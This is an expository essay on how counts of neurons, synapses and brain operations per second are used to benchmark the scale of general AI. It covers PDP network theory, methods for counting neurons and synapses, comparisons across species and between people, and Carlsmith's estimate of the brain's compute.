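# The Brain as a Benchmark for the Scale of General AI: Neurons, Synapses, Parameters and Compute

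## How parallel distributed processing links brain size to model size

The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence, the capacity to learn and carry out almost any kind of intellectual task. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore long used it as a benchmark. They count its parts, or estimate how much computation it does each second, and then ask how large a machine would have to be to match it. A brain is living tissue and a computer program is a list of instructions, so the size of one has no obvious bearing on the size of the other. Comparing them requires a theory of how thinking depends on the parts that do it. Most forecasters who make the comparison rely, whether or not they name it, on parallel distributed processing (PDP), a theory that a group of psychologists and computer scientists developed in the 1980s.

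Neurons are brain cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. One neuron influences another through a junction called a synapse. A synapse can be strong or weak, and it can make the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition).

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 0.5, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A system's running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate it after training, while its training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Measuring a brain at work gives something like a rate, so the natural comparison is with running compute. Training compute also depends on how long the system learns and from how much material.

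In the preface to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) note that a Cray supercomputer could perform about 100 million multiplications a second, roughly $10^8$ FLOP/s, yet showed no natural intelligence. Neurons are slow and noisy by comparison. In the first chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton ask what people have that machines lack. They argue that the brain has a different basic architecture, better suited to tasks in which many weak and ambiguous clues bear on the outcome at once. For example, three smudged letters, each illegible alone, can still make a legible word because only one reading of each fits with the others. They thought the usual answer, that the right software would make a machine as adaptable as a person, was partly right.

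Brain size is relevant only because of that answer. On an older view, which Rogers and McClelland (2014) trace from the late 1950s through the 1970s in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, the mind was a program that manipulated symbols by rules, and theorists could ignore the hardware it ran on. On that view, counting neurons is about as useful as counting a computer's transistors to find out which program it is running. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, a later statement of the PDP approach, replied that the computer analogy is misleading, because hardware seems irrelevant on ordinary computers only because they all share essentially one design. A different design makes different procedures easy or hard, so the hardware is evidence about the procedure.

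### Units, weights and learning

A PDP network consists of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each unit repeats the same small job, and no central program directs the units.

At time $t$, unit $j$ has an activation, a number $a_j(t)$. From this it computes an output $o_j(t)$, which in some models simply equals the activation and in others stays at zero until the activation passes a threshold. The output travels along the unit's connections. Each connection has a weight, written $w_{ij}$ for the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$: positive if $j$ excites $i$, negative if it inhibits $i$, and zero if no connection exists. The receiving unit multiplies each incoming output by its weight and adds up the results to get its net input:

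$$net_i(t) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, o_j(t)$$

An activation rule $F$ then turns the net input into the unit's next activation:

$$a_i(t+1) = F(net_i(t))$$

In some models $F$ also depends on the unit's current activation. Suppose three units with outputs 1, 1 and 0.5 feed a fourth through weights of 0.5, −1 and 2. The net input is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. If $F$ is a threshold at zero, the fourth unit switches on.

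If $F$ passes the net input through unchanged, then, as Rumelhart and McClelland show, taking any number of steps through the network has the same effect as taking one step through a network with different weights. With the weights arranged in a matrix $W$, two steps multiply by $W$ twice, and $W^2$ is another matrix. Ten layers of such units would need about ten times the arithmetic of one layer but compute nothing that one layer could not. The networks of interest therefore have an $F$ with a threshold or an S-shaped curve. The result is an early reason not to treat the number of weights as a measure of ability, since the same amount of arithmetic can add a great deal to what a network can compute, or nothing.

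Whatever such a network retains over the long term lies in its weights. Rumelhart makes this a defining commitment, that "all the knowledge is in the connections", and leaves only short-term storage to the activations. Learning therefore means changing weights, and a learning rule fixes by how much. The simplest goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection should strengthen when the elements at both ends are active together:

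$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, a_i\, o_j$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that controls the size of each change. The delta rule adds a target $t_i$, the activation that a teacher wants from the unit, and makes the change proportional to the error:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - a_i)\, o_j$$

If the fourth unit's $F$ instead passes the net input through unchanged, its activation is 0.5. With a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error is 0.5, and the three weights increase by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.025, to 0.55, −0.95 and 2.025. The same inputs now produce an activation of 0.6125, slightly closer to the target. Training repeats such small adjustments a great many times.

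In this form, the rule works only for units that a teacher can supply with a target, and hidden units, which lie in the interior of a network, have none. Back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in the 1986 work, sends error signals backwards through the weights so that hidden units can learn too. Rogers and McClelland point out that the "deep networks" of later machine learning build on these ideas. This is one reason a 1986 theory of human psychology still bears on how people think about the size of AI systems.

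### Distributed representation

The obvious way for a network of this kind to hold concepts is to give each one its own unit, which is called a local representation. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. The patterns for "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", for example, overlap. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the weights leading out of the active units, and the change carries over to gorillas because many of the same units are active for both. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, corrections to the shared part of the pattern leave the liking for onions associated with the features peculiar to chimpanzees.

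With such patterns, the number of units no longer equals the number of things the network can store. How much can it store, then? In a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's first volume, McClelland works this out for a simple memory that David Willshaw had analysed. Picture 1,000 input units and 1,000 output units with a connection from every input to every output: a million connections, each either on or off. An association pairs a random set of 10 inputs with a random set of 10 outputs, and storing it turns on the 100 connections between them. At recall, an output unit switches on only if all 10 of its connections from the active inputs are on. Mistakes creep in as the memory fills, because other associations will by chance have turned on all 10 connections to some wrong unit. If one tolerates an average of one wrong unit per recall, the number of associations $r$ that the memory can hold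 is about

$$r \approx 0.69\,\frac{n_{in}\, n_{out}}{m_{in}\, m_{out}}$$

where $n$ is the number of units on each side and $m$ the number active in a pattern. Here that gives about 7,000 associations, against 1,000 if each input unit stood for one item. The product in the numerator is the number of connections. Double the units on both sides and the connections quadruple, and with patterns of the same size the capacity nearly quadruples as well.

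So the number of connections in a PDP network can set a calculable limit on what it does, but this calculation covers only memory for arbitrary pairs. Nobody has a comparable formula relating the number of connections to reasoning or language.

### The hundred-step argument

The case for parallelism rests on how few sequential steps the brain has time for. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) notes that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, while neurons have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds. At five milliseconds per step, half a second allows about 100 sequential steps. The best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. Rumelhart, who credits Feldman with the "100-step program" constraint, arrives at the same number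 from mental acts that take about a second, and adds that computer components work in nanoseconds, roughly a million times faster than neurons.

If a hundred simple steps in a row cannot do the job, the brain must do a great deal within each step, and it has enough neurons and synapses to do so. Rumelhart and McClelland used the conventional estimate of $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ neurons, with 1,000 to 100,000 synapses on a single cortical neuron. So many connections also keep the paths between neurons short. If every neuron connects to 1,000 others, four links can reach up to $1{,}000^4 = 10^{12}$ cells, more than the brain contains, so no neuron need be more than about four synapses from any other. They suggested that the brain's power may come from the sheer scale of its parallelism, and that experience with a few hundred fairly complex processors working together was the wrong guide to it.

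The argument is strong against the theories it targets, in which a person recognises a word through a long chain of elementary operations. But it assumes that each step is simple. Rumelhart and McClelland thought it unlikely that a neuron computes anything much more complex than a single computer instruction. If a neuron does far more, a hundred steps amount to more computation than the argument assumes. The argument also covers only quick acts. Working through a proof can take hours, and they expected extended reasoning to take many successive rounds of network activity.

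The hundred-step argument is about brains. A machine whose parts run a million times faster does not need to work in parallel, because it can do the same multiplications one after another. A FLOP count suits the comparison because it measures the number of operations regardless of their order. But the hundred-step limit does not determine how large a machine must be without knowing how many operations the brain performs in each step.

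In this early literature, the size of the brain mostly served as an upper limit on theories. Feldman and colleagues observe that a retina has more than a million ganglion cells (the cells whose fibres carry its output to the brain). A model of vision with a separate unit for every line between two points on the retina would need on the order of $10^{12}$ units. The brain has only about $10^{11}$ neurons, so the model must be wrong as an account of human vision, however well it performs. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that some of their own models strained plausibility in the same way. Forecasters later treated this upper limit as the size a machine must reach, which the argument about retinas does not support.

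### From connections to FLOP

A network's compute can be estimated from its size and how often it updates. For example, a network of 1,000 units with 100 inputs each has 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 weights. In each update, every weight requires one multiplication (the weight times the incoming output) and one addition (to the running total). That is 2 FLOP per weight, or about 200,000 FLOP for the whole network. The activation rule can be ignored because it adds only one small calculation per unit, or 1,000 in total. If the network updates 100 times a second, it uses $2 \times 10^7$ FLOP/s.

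If each unit has 1,000 inputs instead of 100, the number of units stays the same, but the number of weights rises to a million and an update takes 2 million FLOP. Compute depends mainly on the number of connections, so two brains with the same number of neurons could, on this way of counting, differ tenfold in compute.

The first network can be trained with the delta rule if every unit has a target. Each example then takes one update plus a further multiplication and addition for every weight, about 400,000 FLOP in all. A million examples take $4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, as much as running the trained network for five and a half hours. The figure of a million is an assumption about how much the network has to learn and does not follow from the network's size. Every estimate of training compute needs an assumption of this kind.

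### Three identifications

None of this arithmetic concerns brains until someone matches the parts of the network with the parts of the brain. Three matches do the work:

- A unit corresponds to a neuron, so that a count of neurons gives a number of units.
- A weight corresponds to a synapse, so that a count of synapses gives a number of weights (or parameters, as AI researchers usually call them), and each signal that arrives at a synapse costs about 2 FLOP.
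- Weight change corresponds to learning, so that a person's education and a network's training become processes of the same kind, and one can ask what the first would cost in FLOP.

If the small network above represents a piece of tissue with 1,000 neurons and 100,000 synapses, then under the matches it corresponds to a model with 100,000 parameters. Adding a figure for how often the neurons update gives the model's running compute as well. The same calculation for a whole brain gives an estimate of the compute a machine would need, assuming the matches hold.

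All three have a basis in the PDP texts. Rumelhart describes the basic processing unit as "something close to an abstract neuron" and says the units communicate by sending numbers along lines. Rumelhart and McClelland sometimes associate those numbers with average firing rates, and they say the idea that learning modifies connections came from what was known about learning in the brain. Whether real neurons and synapses behave this way is an empirical question.

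Nearly all the arithmetic happens at the connections, so an estimate of running compute could hold even if units match neurons poorly, as long as weights roughly correspond to synapses. The match between weight change and learning matters mainly for training compute. Rumelhart and McClelland's framework leaves open how much knowledge is innate. Genes might fix many of a newborn's connections, and experience would then modify a network that evolution had already shaped. In that case, the weight changes of one lifetime are only part of what produced the adult mind, and a forecaster must decide whether to include evolution's contribution in the estimate of training compute.

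The PDP researchers offered a theory of cognition and did not derive a target for model size from the brain. Rumelhart and McClelland distinguished what they called neurally inspired modelling of cognitive processes from the modelling of neurons, and described their models as coarse approximations of neurophysiology at best. Units in their model of word recognition stand for visual features, letters and words, but they explicitly did not claim that individual neurons do the same. McClelland and colleagues granted that resemblance to the brain made such models more appealing, but said that the main attractions were psychological and computational.

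According to Rogers and McClelland, a PDP model uses tens to thousands of units to approximate states that may exist in populations of up to tens of billions of neurons. A thousand units for ten billion neurons is ten million neurons per unit. One of their examples is a network by the psychologist Jeff Elman that learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. In the process, it developed different internal patterns for nouns and verbs, and for animate and inanimate nouns. The network was meant to show that grammatical categories can emerge without built-in rules, which is easier to see in a small network than in a large one. Rogers and McClelland compare a fully detailed simulation to a map as large as the land itself, which would be too unwieldy to use. This reason for keeping models small doesn't apply to forecasting when a machine will perform as well as a person.

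The 1986 work comes closest to a general claim about size in a short passage on why people are smarter than rats. Some critics had objected that if both minds are PDP networks, the theory cannot explain the difference. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that people have much more cortex, especially in regions not devoted to input or output, and that the extra cortex is presumably located where it can support abilities such as language. They also pointed to the human environment, which includes other people and the cultural devices that people have developed to organise their thinking. They did not estimate how much cortex a mind requires.

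## How many neurons and synapses brains have, and whether more means more ability

Rumelhart and McClelland were repeating a convention when they put the brain at $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ neurons. Published estimates had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that the literature settled on 100 billion around 1991, with no clear study behind the figure. The standard view was also that the brain had a trillion glial cells (supporting, non-neuronal cells), or ten for every neuron. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) describes how researchers using a new counting method found fewer glial cells than neurons.

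### Counting neurons in a liquid

The older technique, stereology, counts cells in sampled slices under a microscope and scales up. It needs careful sampling because neurons are far denser in some parts of the brain than in others. The new method, the isotropic fractionator, dissolves the tissue to remove this unevenness.

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* describes how to count the cells in brain tissue. Researchers weigh blocks of preserved tissue and grind them in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researchers pour the liquid into a graduated cylinder, add a dye that makes DNA glow, note the volume and shake the mixture until the nuclei spread evenly. Then they count the nuclei in four tiny samples. If a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 200 nuclei,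 a millilitre contains 2 million, and 100 millilitres of the liquid came from 200 million cells.

To distinguish neurons from other cells, researchers measure what fraction of the cell nuclei contain NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons. If the tissue had 200 million nuclei and half contain NeuN, it had about 100 million neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect totals for large structures. According to *All brains are made of this*, the method gives results similar to those of stereology.

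In 2009 Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues applied the method to the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, the number most papers now quote. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion of them, or 19 per cent, in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which perception, language and planning largely depend. Nearly all the rest are in the cerebellum, a much smaller structure at the back of the brain, best known for coordinating movement.

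### How firm is 86 billion?

Goriely accepts the method for the sake of argument and asks what four brains can establish. The 2009 paper reported only the mean, the standard deviation, and the smallest and largest counts. With four brains, that leaves two unknown values and two equations, so he could recover the individual counts: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of the wider population is then

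$$\bar{x} \pm t^{*}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 86.1 \pm 3.182 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 86 \pm 13 \text{ billion}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ the number of brains and $t^{*}$ the multiplier for so small a sample. The average could therefore lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

The only other whole-brain study Goriely found, by Roberto Lent's group, used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and obtained an average of 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The men's and women's intervals barely meet. The men's brains were heavier, at 1,509 grams on average against 1,291, and scaling up the women's figure in proportion would bring it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had about 72 billion, while one of 1,386 grams had 62 billion. Age is also a poor explanation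 for the difference, since neuron numbers in the cortex seem to fall little in normal ageing. Goriely suspects that undetected errors in the procedure may differ from one laboratory to another.

The difference between 62 billion and 95 billion neurons matters little to a forecaster who works in orders of magnitude, since both round to $10^{11}$. The count for the cortex is less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, with individuals in each study differing by 100 per cent or more. It is hard to say how much of that spread reflects real differences between people and how much comes from the counting.

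None of the nine people in the whole-brain studies had cognitive impairment. If the counts are right, 62 billion neurons are enough for ordinary human intelligence, so the average count overstates how many it requires.

### Sampling synapses

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. Seeing every synapse in dense tissue requires an electron microscope, which produces a huge amount of data. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and the whole brain is about a million times larger. Estimates of the total are therefore extrapolated from small samples.

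One way to estimate the number of synapses in the human brain is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, this gives $8.6 \times 10^{13}$ to $8.6 \times 10^{14}$ synapses. The familiar range of $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ comes from this calculation, and nearly all of its spread is due to the range in synapses per neuron.

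The upper end of the range looks too high, because it is based on every neuron in the brain having as many synapses as a well-connected neuron in the cortex. Most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only about five synapses each. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells can receive 100,000 each, but there are only about 15 million of them. On these figures the cerebellum has around $10^{12}$ synapses, perhaps 1 per cent of the brain's total, despite having four fifths of the neurons. For the brain to have $10^{15}$ synapses, the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would need more than 60,000 each.

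H01, a 1.05-cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex, provides a check on this. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) mapped it in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the sample from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue beneath. The researchers cut it into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, imaged each one, and trained software to recognise synapses. The software found 149.9 million. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones, and had counted some that were not there. After correcting for these errors, the team estimated 152.8 million. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, though the researchers could not rule out subtle effects of the epilepsy or its treatment.

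Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons in the sample, which works out to roughly 9,400 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, the cortex, with its 16 billion neurons, would have $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ synapses.

The other way to estimate the total is to multiply synapse density by volume. H01 has about 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre, and the human cortex occupies roughly half a million cubic millimetres, which gives $7 \times 10^{13}$ synapses, half the previous estimate. The estimates differ because H01 has a low density of neurons. At that density, the whole cortex would have fewer than 8 billion neurons instead of 16 billion.

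Studies of much smaller samples find far higher densities. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 410 million synapses per cubic millimetre in part of the human entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory. For comparison, it cites 490 million in one layer of Brodmann area 21, more than three times the H01 figure. Area 21 covers much of the fold of the brain that H01 came from.

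Missed synapses cannot explain the gap. Even if the H01 software had missed 35 per cent of all synapses, correcting for that would raise the density to only about 220 million. Researchers who study small samples usually pick spots without cell bodies or blood vessels, whereas H01 includes them. This can explain only part of the gap, because cell bodies and vessels would have to fill about 70 per cent of the tissue to explain all of it, and they do not. Differences between layers probably account for some of the rest. *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses* reports that, in samples of the cortex that processes touch, the average density in the fourth layer was 2.6 times that in the sixth.

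*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, which would give the human cortex $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ synapses. Together, these densities give a range of $0.7 \times 10^{14}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{14}$.

Mouse tissue is a poor substitute for human tissue when estimating the number of synapses in the human cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), from the MICrONS project, reports 524 million synapses in a block measuring 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres. By the team's own checks, 96 per cent of the detections were real and the software found 89 per cent of the synapses present. Correcting for both errors gives about 610 million synapses per cubic millimetre, four times the density in H01. This may still be too low, because the team did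 not attempt reconstruction where the images were poor. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives about a billion per cubic millimetre as the usual figure for mouse cortex. At that density, the human cortex would have $5 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, seven times the total implied by H01.

Human cortex, however, has more synapses per neuron than mouse cortex, and fewer neurons per cubic millimetre. The larger part of the mouse block has 337 million detected synapses and about 84,000 separately traced neurons, or roughly 4,000 synapses per neuron, less than half the H01 figure.

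A brain also has more synapses than connected pairs of neurons, because one neuron can form several synapses on another. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that most connections between two neurons were weak, but in rare cases a single incoming fibre made as many as 50 synapses on the same cell. The kind of network described earlier has one weight for each pair of connected units, so it would represent those 50 synapses with one number.

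### Which part of the brain to count

Uncertainty about density moves the estimate by a factor of about five. The choice of what to count moves it much further.

| What one counts | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, usual range | 86 billion | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | $0.7$ to $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Cerebellum | about 70 billion | about $10^{12}$ |
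| Broca's and Wernicke's areas | about 1 billion | $0.4$ to $2 \times 10^{13}$ |

Broca's and Wernicke's areas are the two regions of the cortex most closely associated with producing and understanding language. The table assigns them 6 per cent of the cortex, a crude estimate based on the fact that they take up about three of the roughly 50 numbered areas into which anatomists divide it. Even so, using the language areas as the benchmark for a language model gives a target up to 250 times smaller than using the top of the range for the whole brain.

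There is a reasonable case for leaving parts of the brain out of the benchmark, because much of the brain does work like coordinating limbs and regulating breathing, which a machine that answers questions in text doesn't need to do. Leaving out the cerebellum reduces the neuron count by a factor of five but barely changes the synapse count. The synapse count is more relevant because most of the arithmetic in a network happens at its connections, so excluding the cerebellum matters less than its share of neurons suggests.

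Comparing a language model with only the brain's language areas is harder to defend. Talking sensibly about kitchens, for example, requires knowledge of kitchens, and most of that knowledge is presumably elsewhere in the brain. Rumelhart and McClelland drew on the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's studies of people with brain damage. Luria found that many parts of the cortex contributed to every complex ability he examined, including reading and understanding language, and that damage to any of these parts impaired the ability without abolishing it. If he was right, no small region does what a language model does, and the whole cortex is the better comparison.

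### Comparing species

Neuron count is a meaningful benchmark only if animals with more neurons are generally more capable. Brain mass alone is a poor guide to neuron count, because neuron density varies between groups of mammals. Larger brains generally have less densely packed neurons, but according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, this decline is less steep in primates. A large primate brain therefore has more neurons in its cortex than another mammal's brain of the same size. The same review puts the human cortex at 12 to 16 billion neurons, compared with 6 to 11 billion in the cortex of whales and elephants, whose brains are much larger.

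Humans have about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate with a brain their size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain fits the rules that hold for other primates, including the ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. The total number of neurons, however, is higher than in any other primate. The paper suggests that the great apes could not get enough food to support more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow overcame that limit. On this account, the size of the human brain reflects how much food our ancestors could get, so it need not be the size at which general intelligence becomes possible.

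This fits the idea that the number of neurons in the cortex largely determines ability, and many people have read it that way. The African elephant shows why the idea has to be about the cortex rather than the whole brain. *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. If the total determined ability, elephants should be more intelligent than people. But about 98 per cent of those neurons were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as a human cortex. Someone who thinks neuron counts determine ability can therefore still rank elephants below humans by counting only the cortex.

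The same comparison fails for the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) used stereology to estimate that it has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part that makes up most of the cortex in mammals. That is well above 21 billion, the highest of the three human averages. It is also several times the range in the review above, so either whale species differ a great deal or the methods do. Pilot whales are social animals and capable learners, but nobody has shown that they reason or communicate at a human level.

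One could doubt the count of whale neurons, or argue that whales have abilities people have not found a way to test, or that an animal without hands has little opportunity to show what it can do. One could also say that whale neurons have fewer or less useful connections. That may well be right, but it would mean that the number of neurons alone is not enough.

No test of general ability works equally well for whales, dogs and people, so rankings of species by intelligence rest largely on informal judgement. Comparing these rankings with neuron counts can show a rough tendency at best, not how much ability a tenfold increase in neurons would add. And since only humans have anything like human intelligence, comparing species cannot show whether it requires 16 billion neurons in the cortex.

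### Comparing people

For humans, there are proper cognitive tests and large samples. Researchers compare people's test scores with their brain volume, measured by magnetic resonance imaging. *Meta-analysis of Associations between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019), which used an analysis fixed in advance, found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a reasoning test in 13,608 adults in Britain.

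With samples of this size the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so brain volume accounts for about 4 to 6 per cent of the differences in scores. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score, on average, 3.6 points above the mean on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, though many people with smaller brains would score higher than they do.

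Volume is also a doubtful proxy for neuron count. Among the five women's brains in Lent's study, heavier brains did not tend to have more neurons, though five brains are too few to show much. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* also found no such tendency in 19 male mice of the same age. If people resemble mice in this respect, the correlation between volume and test scores is not due to neuron count. No study has compared neuron counts with test scores in a large group of people, because the counting method destroys the brain.

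So the human studies test the benchmark only weakly. They also cover a narrow range, since healthy adults' brains differ in size by tens of per cent, while the estimates forecasters compare differ by factors of ten or a hundred. A slight effect across the human range is compatible with a very large effect across a hundredfold range. Much of the variation between people may also come from how their brains developed and what they learned.

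### Why people are smarter than rats

Rumelhart and McClelland attributed the difference to extra cortex in the right places and to culture. Their example of such a place was the angular gyrus, which lies between the language and visual areas. Damage to it causes serious trouble with language and with connecting words to meanings.

Rumelhart and McClelland claimed that chimpanzees have no angular gyrus. Anatomists might dispute that today, since other primates have regions in a similar position that many regard as counterparts, but the argument doesn't depend on it. They observed that the cells of the angular gyrus are arranged much like those in the rest of the cortex, and thought it plausible that the region matters because of what it can connect, rather than any special machinery inside it. If so, extra tissue could produce a new ability in the right place but might add little elsewhere,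 and a total count of neurons or synapses cannot distinguish the two cases.

Long multiplication is an example of what culture adds to ability. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but a child can do it on paper, because each step uses only simple arithmetic and the child can write down the intermediate results. The child's ability depends on a method that other people worked out long ago, as well as on the child's brain.

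Rumelhart and McClelland did not say how much of the gap between people and rats comes from cortex and how much from culture, and the two may not be separable. Culture alone cannot explain the gap, since a rat raised among books would not learn to read. But people who lived shortly before the invention of writing had brains about as large as ours, so whatever writing and mathematics have since added to human thought came without an increase in neurons.

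## Estimating the brain's operations per second from its synapses

To estimate the brain's operations per second from its synapses, one needs to know how many synapses it has, how often signals arrive at each one, and how much arithmetic each signal requires. The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith calls estimating from synapses the mechanistic method. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he gives it more weight than his other methods, which start from the retina, energy use and communication.

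A neuron is full of chemistry, and simulating all of it would take an absurd amount of computing. Carlsmith's way round this is to look only at signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that got those signals right for every cell would therefore have the brain's abilities, even if it left out most of the chemistry. He splits the cost into three parts:

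$$\text{total} = \text{standard neuron signalling} + \text{learning} + \text{other signalling}$$

Standard signalling covers what happens when a spike reaches a synapse, and how the receiving neuron "decides" whether to fire.

### The cost of a spike

For the synapses, the estimate is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse}$$

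Carlsmith takes $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival. The lowest values give

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

and the highest give

$$10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Each connection in a PDP network takes two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition. One might be enough for a synapse, because a spike either arrives or doesn't, which leaves nothing to multiply. When a spike arrives, the machine adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's running total, and otherwise it does nothing. The addition need not be very precise. Most published estimates of how much information a synapse's strength carries are a few bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

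Real synapses are more complicated than this. The effect of a spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and its timing can determine whether it combines with other spikes to make the neuron fire. Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, allowed 40 FLOP for this response alone. Synapses are also unreliable, since a spike releases its chemical messenger only with a certain probability. Carlsmith thinks a program could imitate this with little computation by drawing random numbers, though Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in some more complicated way. Nobody has measured the figure of 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for whatever else the simple picture misses.

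### How often neurons fire

Neurons fire much less often on average than the roughly 100 times a second that many earlier estimates of the brain's computing power assumed, though some can fire that fast. Recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these may be too high, because researchers find neurons by detecting their spikes with an electrode, and so tend to miss those that rarely fire. Carlsmith cites a 2005 paper by Shoham and colleagues on these "silent" neurons, which by one estimate make up more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex.

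The best evidence for low rates is the brain's limited energy supply, which caps the average rate because every spike uses energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex can sustain about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose assumptions that all probably understate the energy a spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. This argument doesn't share the bias of the recordings, because the brain's energy use includes every neuron's spikes, recorded or not, but it does depend on an accurate figure for the energy each spike uses.

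Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. He grants that 10 is possible, but then Lennie's estimate would be off by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the top of his compute range would rise to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s.

The brain's energy budget also makes it doubtful that the highest values can all hold at once. A spike that reaches 10,000 synapses should use more energy than one that reaches 1,000, so a brain with more synapses can sustain fewer spikes on the same energy. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but doesn't adjust his figures for it. The cortical tissue samples also suggest that $10^{15}$ synapses is too many. Using $3 \times 10^{14}$ synapses with his other high values lowers the top of the range to $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s.

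### The decision to fire

Simulating the neurons themselves may add substantially to the total, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. The synapse estimate counts operations only when a spike occurs, but a simulation may have to check whether each neuron fires at every time step. With a thousand time steps and one spike per second, one neuron needs as many updates per second as a thousand synapses.

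How much each check costs depends on the model of the neuron. Carlsmith scales up three common ones to $10^{11}$ neurons:

| Model of the neuron | Cost of an update | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold-like rule, as in artificial networks | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 100 | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich model, which imitates many observed firing patterns | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | 13,000 | about $10^{15}$ |
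| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about $10^{17}$ |

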